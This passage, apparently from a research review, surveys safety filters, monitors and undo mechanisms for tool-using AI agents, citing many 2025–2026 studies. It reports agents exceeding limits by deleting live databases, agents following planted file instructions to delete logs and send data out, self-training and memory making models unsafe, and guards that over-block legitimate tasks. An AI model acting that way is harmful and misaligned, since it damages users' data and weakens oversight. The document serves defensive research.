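For each combination of abstract state and action, the engineer lists every abstract state that could come next. The logs then show how often each one did. Suppose the office agent merges two tables and the list has three outcomes: the merge works, nothing changes, or customer records are lost. The shares in the logs are estimates of the true probabilities, so Baheri and Wei surround them with a confidence set. It contains every set of probabilities for the listed outcomes whose total difference from the estimates is at most

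$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\left(\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded outcomes, $k$ is the number of possible outcomes, $R$ is the number of combinations to estimate, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that any of the confidence sets excludes the true probabilities. With 4,000 recorded outcomes, three possible outcomes, 96 combinations and $\delta = 5\%$, $\beta$ is about 0.068. The total difference counts each shift in probability twice, once where it is removed and once where it is added, so up to 3.4% of the probability can shift to harm in one step. Even if all 4,000 recorded merges went well, the method allows for a 3.4% chance that the next one loses records.

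Earlier results affect what a working agent tries next, so its logs need careful handling. For example, if an agent gives up on a command after its first failure, the failure rate in its log depends on when it stopped. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by fixing a number $n$ for each combination before looking at the data and using exactly the first $n$ outcomes. If the log contains fewer than $n$, the method treats the probabilities as completely unknown, so any outcome on the list could have probability 1.

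The next step is to work out the highest possible risk over a whole task. Let $\bar V_k(s)$ be the bound on the risk of harm within $k$ steps of abstract state $s$. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT, and $\bar V_0$ is 0 in all other states. The recursion is

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $D(s)$ contains the permitted actions and $C_{s,a}$ is the confidence set. At each step, the calculation picks the most dangerous permitted action and the most dangerous probabilities that the data allow.

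Reachability analysis for a car assumes that the fallback policy minimizes the risk of a crash. This calculation instead treats the agent as an opponent. As a result, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the logs, no agent restricted to permitted actions has a risk above $\bar V_T(s_0)$ in a task of $T$ steps that starts in $s_0$. The bound holds even if the agent uses the whole transcript, acts at random or is malicious.

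If merging tables were the most dangerous permitted action, and the agent could merge ten times in a task, the bound would be $1-(1-0.034)^{10}$, or about 29%. To get the bound below 5%, the company would need a record of about 180,000 successful merges with no failures.

To build the filter, the algorithm starts with every action permitted and forbids them one at a time until the bound is within a chosen limit. It prioritizes removals that greatly reduce the risk without hindering the task. It always finds a filter that meets the limit, because permitting only HALT brings the risk to zero.

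### How the filter performed

Baheri and Wei first used a seven-by-seven grid with a dangerous block in the middle, where they could calculate the risk exactly. An agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner in at most 16 steps, and its moves went wrong 16% of the time. Without a filter, the worst possible agent almost always entered the block.

They drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes and built a new filter from each. The true worst-case risk stayed below both the certified risk and the 10% limit every time. With 2,500 logged runs per dataset, the average certified risk was 7.6% and the average true risk was 0.2%. With 12,000 runs, the figures were 7.4% and 0.8%. The method is sound here but very cautious. One filter forbade about half of all state-action combinations. If the method could have used every sample in the log, forbidding about a quarter would have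 been enough.

The second environment was a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then make one authorized change to live files. It could cause harm in two ways: by opening the live files for writing before it had confirmation and then changing or deleting them, or by deleting other files and then sending data out. Baheri and Wei built five filters from the logs of 4,000 runs in which a scripted agent did neither. The table shows the averages over 200 repetitions.

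| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial agent | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids combinations seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Treats observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

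The second row shows how a method fails when it treats something it has never seen as impossible. Baheri and Wei's filter instead blocks an unseen combination if harm is on its list of outcomes, so the logs don't need to contain any accidents.

Finally, they put the same filter in front of seven agents: the scripted one, and three small Qwen2.5 models that were each tested with and without random variation in their output. Each agent did 150 runs. In 39 of these, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the live system's logs and email them out. Without the filter, up to 84.7% of an agent's runs caused harm. With it, none of the 1,050 runs did.

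The filter sometimes improved performance too. When it blocked a call, the model could try again a limited number of times. A three-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. With the filter, it went back for confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. The smallest model, in its version without random variation, began every run with the forbidden call and never completed the task.

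This is good evidence that the filter can control models it was not built for. It is weaker evidence that the filter would work at real companies, because Baheri and Wei designed the file system themselves and could choose predicates that captured everything relevant in it.

### How much comes from the engineer's list

The engineer's list of possible outcomes can matter more than the data. In the merging example, if lost records are on the list, 4,000 perfect merges still leave a possible risk of 3.4% per merge. If the engineer leaves them off, the certified risk is zero even with no data. Adding an outcome that never happens only makes the filter more cautious, but omitting one that can happen voids the guarantee.

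The certified risk of zero in the file system must have come mainly from the list. With 4,000 samples, a permitted action with harm among its listed outcomes would usually add at least two percentage points to the bound. The actions that remained permitted could therefore hardly lead to harm, according to the list. In the grid, by contrast, the certified risk of about 7% depended on the data, because a move next to the dangerous block could always go wrong.

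Baheri and Wei state this requirement openly, and it isn't necessarily a weakness. Engineers often know what a command can do without knowing how often each outcome occurs. For a rare disaster, a correct list of what commands can do is more useful than thousands of logs in which nothing went wrong. But the method then works much like a set of hand-written rules, with a calculation that checks how the rules combine over several steps.

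Accident reports show how hard it is to write such a list in advance. The predicate "the list of things to destroy includes the live platform" would have let a filter stop Grigorev's agent, but that predicate is much easier to think of after the accident. In the PocketOS case, the filter would have needed information showing that a key found on the user's computer could delete the live database, and it would have had to intercept the request that used the key.

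Twenty predicates allow about a million abstract states, and with 50 types of action there are about 52 million combinations. This raises $\beta$ only from 0.068 to about 0.106, because $R$ appears only inside a logarithm. Getting enough data is harder. Ten million tool calls a day, spread evenly, would take 57 years to provide 4,000 samples of every combination. Real calls are concentrated in far fewer combinations, so the filter might handle routine work well but block unusual jobs whenever the list includes harm.

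The software must also be able to evaluate the predicates from its records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of checking sequences of tool calls against formal rules depends as much on what the log records as on what the rules can express. For example, the software can't check a rule about whether a backup works if the log shows only that someone started one.

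### A test that can reject predicates but not confirm them

Baheri and Wei provide a statistical test of the Markov assumption. For a given abstract state and action, the test compares what happened next in runs that reached that state from different previous states. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the abstract state omits information that affects what happens next.

For example, suppose the office agent's state records that a backup exists but not whether it is complete. Deletions are recoverable after a finished backup but not after an interrupted one. The test could detect this difference, and the engineer would then know to add a predicate.

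The test did not reject the Markov assumption for any of the combinations with enough data to test, 160 in the grid and 15 in the file system. When the researchers removed the predicate for whether the agent had confirmation, the test rejected the assumption in four of seven combinations.

A clean result doesn't show that the predicates are good enough. The test covers only combinations that appear often in the logs, and it looks back only one step. It may miss the effect of something that happened ten steps earlier, or of a fact that no log records. Looking further back requires much more data. When the researchers also included the previous action, no combination in the grid had enough data to test. An engineer who adds a predicate because of a failed test needs fresh logs for the certificate, since the old logs influenced the choice of predicate.

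The theory allows for predicates that are only nearly sufficient. If the unrecorded history can change the next-step probabilities by a total of at most $\eta$, the bound rises by at most $T\eta/2$. With $\eta = 0.02$ and ten steps, it rises by at most ten percentage points. But $\eta$ can't be estimated nearly this precisely from the logs. In the file system, chance alone could produce an apparent $\eta$ of up to about 0.20. A true value of 0.20 would make the bound worthless, because it would add 100 percentage points over ten steps.

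### Rules for tool calls

Simpler filters apply rules to tool calls without estimating probabilities. *AgentTrust* has 170 rules and four possible verdicts: allow, warn, block, or send for review. It can suggest a safer version of a command, and if the checker fails, it sends the action for review instead of letting it through. On 300 scenarios created for the project, 95% of its verdicts were correct. That leaves about 15 mistakes, and the overall rate doesn't show how serious they were.

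Rules can also cover sequences of tool calls. *Soteria* (2026) uses a language model to turn a company's written policies into formal conditions on individual calls and their order. It checks the agent's plan in advance, so when it blocks a call, the agent can return to a verified plan, which is more useful than just refusing the call. However, the formal conditions can misrepresent the policy.

A safety check can make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small programs that check a tool call's arguments and the contents of a database before the call runs. These programs can raise the task completion rate by stopping errors that would corrupt the data unnoticed and make the task impossible to finish.

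In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules this kind of filter can enforce. The filter can enforce "never pay one person more than a set amount per day" by keeping a running total, but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must decide before the payment goes out and can't take it back. Ray's results about what a filter can enforce also assume that it can correctly check the conditions in its rules. That is simple for a payment total but harder for whether an email contains private information, which usually requires a fallible judge.

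A statistical guarantee for such a judge may be of little use. Ray tried to set thresholds for 23 language model judges so that each would miss at most 5% of violations, but every threshold blocked everything. This was unavoidable because each calibration used only about 17 known violations, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, however good the judge is.

### Guards that predict consequences

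Instead of relying on outcomes written down by hand, a safety filter can use a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as its world model. It predicts an action's immediate and delayed consequences, compares them with a list of policies, and sends risky actions back to the agent with an explanation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of Python, which gets a project running but breaks other software that depends on the old version.

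Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% for SafePred on their benchmarks. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that SafePred caught only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs on four other benchmarks and usually took seven or eight seconds per check. The paper's own guard, also called DreamGuard, replaces the language model's written predictions with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the task and scores the risk of each proposed action. It takes about 0.025 seconds per check.

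On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe test runs. It transferred less well to a second benchmark, where it raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs. In a live test with GPT-5.1, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness, the best balance of the guards tested. DreamGuard sets its thresholds using only safe runs, so the calibration controls its false alarm rate but not how often it misses harmful actions.

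*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigated why predictions help. In simulated office work, forcing four models to act only on approved predictions raised all of their safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about 6.3 times as many tokens. In household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful fell for three of the four models. Predictions were much less reliable further ahead, where a predictive guard is supposed to have an advantage.

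The researchers then altered the predictions. With one model, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by a further 3.5 points and lowered the task completion score by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. Some of the apparent benefit therefore comes from interrupting the agent, because an agent that takes fewer actions has fewer chances to cause harm.

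Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a sandbox and gave the guard the immediate result, but the agent still broke safety rules later in the task. An action can pass a one-step check and still leave the agent in a position where its next mistake does serious damage. Baheri and Wei's recursion accounts for this by adding up risk over the whole task, as long as the abstract state records what changed.

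### When the agent's weights keep changing

A guard that depends on the behavior of one version of an agent can go out of date within hours if the agent changes as often as Composer does. *ProbGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) uses predicates and a Markov chain much as Baheri and Wei do, but its chain describes what one agent tends to do next. It uses the chain to estimate the chance that the task will remain safe, and intervenes if that chance is too low.

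In simulated household tasks, ProbGuard's strictest setting reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but task completion fell from 59.4% to 10.4%. When ProbGuard warned the agent instead of stopping it, unsafe outcomes were 14.1% and task completion was 47.7%. The researchers learned each chain from 30 runs, but by their own analysis, a formal guarantee for these tasks needs between 530 and 100,000 runs. If an update changes the agent's behavior, the chain must be learned again from new runs.

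Because ProbGuard models one agent's habits, it can leave a dangerous permission in place if that agent never misuses it, whereas Baheri and Wei have to consider what the worst possible agent would do with it. But their certificate remains valid when the agent's weights, notes or instructions change, because these affect only which permitted actions it chooses. The agent can even explore at random among the permitted actions without exceeding the certified risk.

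Baheri and Wei's bound also holds whether the agent stops after a refusal or immediately tries something else that is forbidden. Ray shows that you can't tell from an unfiltered agent's logs which it will do.

Updating the agent can reveal that the abstract state is missing a predicate. Suppose the old version always compared two tables before merging them, but the abstract state doesn't record whether it did. The logs contain 4,000 successful merges. After an update, the agent skips the comparison to save time, and many merges lose records, but the certificate still uses the old success rate. The Markov test would not have caught the problem before the update, because the logs contained no merges without a comparison.

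New tools also make filtering difficult. If the agent writes a script, "run script" could mean almost anything, so the filter has to check each call the script makes or treat the script as a new, unknown action. The facts in the abstract state must also come from the environment. If the filter relies on the agent's own notes to decide whether a user confirmed an action, an update that changes how the agent takes notes can change what the filter permits.

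Even a valid certificate limits the risk for only one task, and small risks add up over many tasks. A company that wants to protect its only customer database for a year needs a bound that covers the whole year, and the number of steps $T$ would be enormous.

### Getting permission for something new

A fixed filter can keep an agent from ever learning that a forbidden action is safe. The filter blocks an action when there is too little evidence that it is safe, and a blocked action produces no new evidence. The agent can get better at choosing among permitted actions, but its permissions stay the same.

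SafeOpt partly avoids this problem because a result at 2 gigabytes is evidence about what happens at 2.1. Abstract states have no such measure of distance, so in Baheri and Wei's method, a thousand safe merges of test tables provide no evidence about merging live ones if the two are separate combinations.

Other work lets the filter change. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first collects samples and uses them to define a set of possible environments. Its filter permits exactly the policies that are safe in every environment in that set, so it is no more restrictive than the evidence requires. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the filter while the agent explores. It assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not, much like Baheri and Wei's list of outcomes. The filter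 can start cautious and permit more as the estimates improve, but the designers still have to decide how to balance exploration against safety.

Recalculating a certificate regularly weakens its statistical guarantee only slightly. Each certificate has its own chance $\delta$ of being wrong, so a company that recalculates weekly could divide its 5% error allowance by 52. In the merging example, this raises $\beta$ from 0.068 to 0.082.

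Collecting the data is a bigger problem. If an unfamiliar action destroys something 1% of the time, gathering 4,000 samples on live data would destroy about 40 things. Staff records could help, since the environment should respond the same way to people and agents. But an experienced administrator may check several things before running a command, and if the predicates don't record those checks, the administrator's success rate is weak evidence of how an agent that skips them would perform.

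The remaining options are to run trials on a copy of the system, if a good enough one exists, or on a live system where someone can reverse the result. A live trial is safe only if the result can actually be reversed, and the agent needs confirmation of this before it acts.

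## Undoing an agent's actions

Blocking risky actions is one way to make exploration safe. Another is to let the agent make mistakes and ensure that someone can undo them. The only loss from a failed experiment is then the time it takes to undo its effects, much as in a simulator.

People use "undo" loosely to mean either restoring or compensating. If the office agent overwrites a spreadsheet, an administrator can restore yesterday's version. If the agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one payment, it has only compensated the customer, who was still short of money for a few days. Stopping the agent prevents further changes but leaves every wrong edit in place.

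### Learning the way back

Robots have no built-in way to undo their actions, so *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for teaching them to do so. The robot has a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that tries to return everything to its starting condition.

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy estimates how well it could get back afterwards. If a successful reset scores 1 and a failed one 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back.
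3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over.
4. If nothing interrupts the attempt, the reset policy runs at the end of it. Both policies learn from their own attempts.
5. If resetting fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the scene by hand.

This is a learned version of Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return home. Estimates for unfamiliar states can be badly wrong, so in most experiments the researchers trained 20 networks and blocked an action if any network's estimate for it fell below the threshold.

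In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm learned to push a puck as well as it did with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A simulated robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended up running better, probably because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

Like PAINT, the method can't prevent the first accident, because the robot learns about danger by encountering it. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

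### Charging the agent for lost options

Measuring an agent's side effects against the starting state can lead it to interfere with other people. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, where a customer is about to eat a dish. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent whose goal is to keep the starting state reachable has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Some of the agents tested in the paper did so. An office agent with the same goal might stop staff from deleting their own files.

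Their alternative subtracts a penalty from the reward. The agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare with and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The measure $d$, called relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from $s$ to $x$.

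Suppose a folder has ten possible arrangements, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing. Renaming a file keeps all ten within reach, so the penalty is zero. Deleting the only copy of one file leaves seven, so $d$ is 0.3. Deleting everything leaves one, so $d$ is 0.9. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could still reach the baseline state, so it would give both deletions the maximum penalty. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the smaller loss.

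A baseline in which the agent never acted solves the sushi problem but creates another. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and project both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects. In their grid worlds, this baseline combined with relative reachability avoided all of these problems.

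Nobody can calculate the exact measure for a real office, because that requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, and a system with a million states has a trillion such pairs. The measure also gives every state equal weight, so losing an arrangement of temporary files counts as much as losing an arrangement of customer records.

An agent will still take a penalized action if the reward is large enough. With $\beta = 10$, it will delete everything in the folder for any reward above 9. Krakovna and colleagues want this flexibility because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. But a strict ban is better for protecting a company's only customer database.

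### Snapshots

Changes to software are easier to undo than changes to a physical space such as a kitchen, because a computer can save an exact copy of its files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of the agent's transcript and workspace files before each decision by the language model. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what went wrong. The system then restores the transcript and files together and adds the summary.

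In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, including six that were damaged on purpose. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that carried on from there made new damaged files that didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. An agent that started afresh after each failure got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it met eight requirements after 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs, and met all ten.

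On 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. It also recovered 30% of 50 runs that had failed repeatedly, compared with 8% when the same runs continued from the same point without it.

These are large gains, but the team built that benchmark itself, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the main benchmark, the agent also learns which requirement it has failed, whereas an office agent may not find out for weeks that a merge lost records.

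Restoring only part of the saved state can be worse than not rewinding at all. When the researchers rewound the transcript but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without AgentRewind. The agent was then working from a transcript that no longer matched its files.

The summary can cause a similar mismatch. "This setting overwrites the originals" is still true after a rewind, but "I have backed up the table" is false if the backup was made after the checkpoint. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore store lessons separately from claims about the current state. Their system also looks for the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, which keeps as much good work as possible. The system raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

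AgentRewind restores only the workspace files. If the agent pays a supplier and then rewinds to a point before the payment, the money is still gone, and the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) states that a restored agent can repeat irreversible requests unless the system records their effects and replays the recorded results instead of sending the requests again.

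### Compensating actions

A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that all of them take effect or none do. This doesn't work for bookings with an airline, a railway and two hotels, because no single system controls them all. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for long jobs of this kind. Each step $T_i$ comes with a compensating action $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs $C_{j-1}, C_{j-2}, \ldots, C_1$, undoing the completed steps in reverse order.

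*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to a team of language model agents. In its main example, the agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, then replans the affected part. It stores confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the agents' transcripts because language models lose track of details in long conversations.

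Suppose the three cancellations cost $20, nothing and $150. The traveller has then paid $170 and has no trip. Booking the flight last would be cheaper, but the hotel dates depend on the flight.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems, such as rescheduling a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new schedule that left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home. SagaLLM uses separate checking agents, each with only a short context, to catch such errors. They report that its plans were more consistent. But changing a schedule is much easier than getting money back from an airline, so these tests provide little evidence about how often compensation works in real use.

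### Rehearsal and delay

An agent can also test an unfamiliar command, such as "compact", on a copy of the system. It compares the copy before and after, and runs the command on the live system only if the changes are the intended ones.

A rehearsal is informative only if the live system hasn't changed since the agent copied it. If Grigorev's agent had rehearsed its destroy command before it replaced the state file, the result might have looked harmless. The copy also needs to be cut off from the network, or the rehearsal may send real emails. ToolEmu, a testing system from 2024, needs no copy because a language model imitates the tools, but the imitation may get an important consequence wrong.

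With delayed execution, the system accepts a command but waits before carrying it out, so that someone can cancel it. Railway's web dashboard delayed deletions this way, but the route the PocketOS agent used did not. Delay works even for emails and payments, because a command cancelled in time leaves nothing to undo.

Delaying a deletion helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and a deletion waiting in a queue has no effect that would alert anyone. When an agent deletes a database table, it is better to hide the table at once and erase it 48 hours later. Any program that needs the table will then fail while the data can still be restored. Delaying actions also slows down useful work, since the agent can't build on a result it doesn't have yet.

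### Looking for an undo before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that looks for a way to reverse each tool call before allowing it. People first write down whether and how the effects of each tool that changes something could be reversed. Each entry falls into one of five types: an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, a compensating action with some loss, an irreversible use of something, or an effect on the outside world. The last two types score 0, and the others score up to 1.

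The filter assembles a sequence of undo steps and gives it the score of its lowest-scoring step. If undoing a job takes steps that score 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.80. If the job also emails a customer, the score falls to zero. The filter never runs the sequence, so a high score means only that an undo should exist according to the entries.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points out of 1 on the airline tasks, but the stronger models mostly did worse. In the shop, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The filter often blocked returns and exchanges there that the customers may well have wanted.

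Even the airline gains may have little to do with being able to undo actions. When the researchers removed every type of undo except exact inverses, of which the airline had none, the filter blocked nearly every call that would change anything. The model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full filter in the same series of tests. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with predictive guards also suggested that some of the benefit may come from making an agent do less. Task scores also don't measure how much harm a filter prevents.

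### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes. It covers 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

| Class | What can be undone | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing | Act | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
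| R2 | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without permission | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in the least reversible class. A tool's class can depend on its arguments. The system assigns any unrecognized call to R4.

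An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition, because a copy of the data existed but only Railway could restore it.

The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with the help of AI. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and gave 148 a rating. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft label and 67 were in a less reversible class than the draft. The counts in the table are therefore rough and may overstate reversibility.

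The protocol has its own labels, which a tool's maker can use to mark the tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their five classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and the results differed for 118. The standard labels can't express compensation, so the conversion put no tools in R2. For 20 tools, a filter that relied on the standard labels would have skipped an approval that the draft classes require. These counts measure only how often the two sets of labels disagree, because neither set is known to be right.

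The researchers then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model, to see where their filter would have asked for approval. Some runs contained planted instructions from an attacker. The researchers could identify the action responsible for 29 of the successful attacks. Their filter would have paused all 29 actions, while a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes data would have paused 18.

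All 11 of the extra catches depend on the filter treating a web page fetch as a possible leak once the agent has read any data, because the request can carry data out. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the filter caught only 18. The filter also didn't reduce interruptions. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule.

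### When undoing destroys someone else's work

Suppose a shared file lists the office's opening hours as 9 to 5 and its contact person as Ana. The system saves a snapshot, and then the agent wrongly changes the hours to 8 to 5. Later, a colleague changes the contact to Ben. When someone notices the agent's mistake and restores the snapshot, the hours are corrected, but the contact also goes back to Ana.

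Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an edit in this situation, each on four versions of a file. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the colleague's work every time. A rule that restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did kept both the mistake and the colleague's work. A three-way merge compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, then removed only the agent's change. In the example, it would give hours of 9 to 5 and Ben as the contact. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged, and a person would have to resolve the conflict.

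Databases have the same problem. In another test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. A third example involves Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Its standard command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) undid a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. So checking that the system looks as it did before the agent acted isn't enough.

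Undo tools can also fail for simpler reasons. One tool for changing a database made each change permanent before it returned a result, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. The researchers could reverse the change only because they had saved the old values themselves.

### What no undo can reach

A company can restore its own records from a backup, but it can't undo a disclosure to an outsider. If the office agent emails the salary list to a customer, the customer may read or forward it before the company deletes the message. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi place any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the message.

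Payments are somewhat easier to undo, because money is interchangeable and a refund can replace it. But the refund usually depends on the recipient or a bank. It may take days or involve a fee, and if the money went to a thief, it may never come. Messages that prompt action are harder to undo. If the agent tells a supplier to cancel an order and the supplier sells the goods to someone else, retracting the message won't get them back.

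In all these cases, the change is in systems or minds that the agent doesn't control. Delaying actions, requiring approval and limiting what the agent can send are more useful than any snapshot.

### How rare rollback is

When an agent keeps memories between sessions, undoing a bad memory also requires finding the actions it caused. Suppose an administrator discovers the office agent's bad note about deleting old material. Removing the note prevents further deletions, but the administrator also needs a list of what the agent has already deleted because of it. The agent can supply that list only if it recorded which note led to each action.

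Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other stored state. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, and only 27 provide any form of rollback. None of the works from before 2025 provide it, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. The survey isn't exhaustive, and it covers published work rather than what companies run internally.

Among the 27, some systems can revert a stored fact, others can compensate for a half-finished job, and very few can deal with effects on the outside world. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds after stored information becomes unreliable, or what resources it requires.

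### Does easy undo encourage carelessness?

The ability to undo actions is supposed to make an agent somewhat bolder. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, a simulated arm removed a peg from a hole, and a reset policy put it back. As the reset policy improved, it let the arm move further from the hole. This is sensible as long as the agent correctly judges what it can reverse.

Waghmare and Sufi's replay of old recordings shows how an undo can reduce supervision. They simulated a system that saves a private file before the agent adds to it, which moves the action to R1 and removes the need for approval. Fifteen actions qualified, and all 15 files could be restored exactly. But 14 of those actions were in runs with planted instructions. The backup would therefore have spared users one interruption in harmless runs while removing 14 chances for a person to notice that something was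 wrong. Because the replay only applied a rule to old recordings, it doesn't show how people or agents behave when they know they can undo things.

If operators review less because they can undo mistakes, the added damage could easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose reviewers let through two mistakes a month and an undo reverses 95% of them. About one mistake a year then does lasting damage. If the company stops reviewing because it trusts the undo, and 60 mistakes a month get through, three a month do lasting damage.

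Training could have a similar effect on agents. If the reward depends only on the final result, a mistake that the agent rewinds doesn't lower its reward, so the agent may learn to be careless and stay careless in systems that have no snapshots. Developers could discourage this by penalizing each rewind, although too large a penalty would teach the agent to leave mistakes uncorrected. Companies can watch for carelessness by tracking how often anyone has to undo an agent's work. They can also test their backups by restoring one occasionally.

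## Testing what an agent has learned before it takes effect

A filter that checks one tool call at a time can miss the effect of a learned update. Suppose the office agent notices that complaints about access stop when it shares a folder with the whole company, and it saves a note saying so. Each time it shares a folder, it is responding to a genuine request, and an administrator would probably approve. After three months, half of the company's private folders are open to everyone. The easiest way to prevent this would have been to catch the note before the agent acted on it.

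*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that tests for gradual harms need whole interaction histories, with repeated requests, pauses between sessions and different memory settings.

### Four ways for learning to go wrong

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent's own learning leads to harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows for each task).

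To test changes to weights, the researchers compared the safety of models before and after the models trained themselves, mostly on tasks they had created. Every model became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One computer-using agent avoided phishing websites before this training but clicked on them afterwards. Extra safety training repaired little of the damage. It raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

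The memory experiments did not change the model's weights. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarized the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these summaries in its prompt, but only 54.4% with them.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory showed that an action had earned good ratings but was wrong for the current user. In one, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Seven leading models of the time chose the unsafe action in 71.8% of cases on average. They never chose it when they had no memory. Telling them to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced the average to 51.4%.

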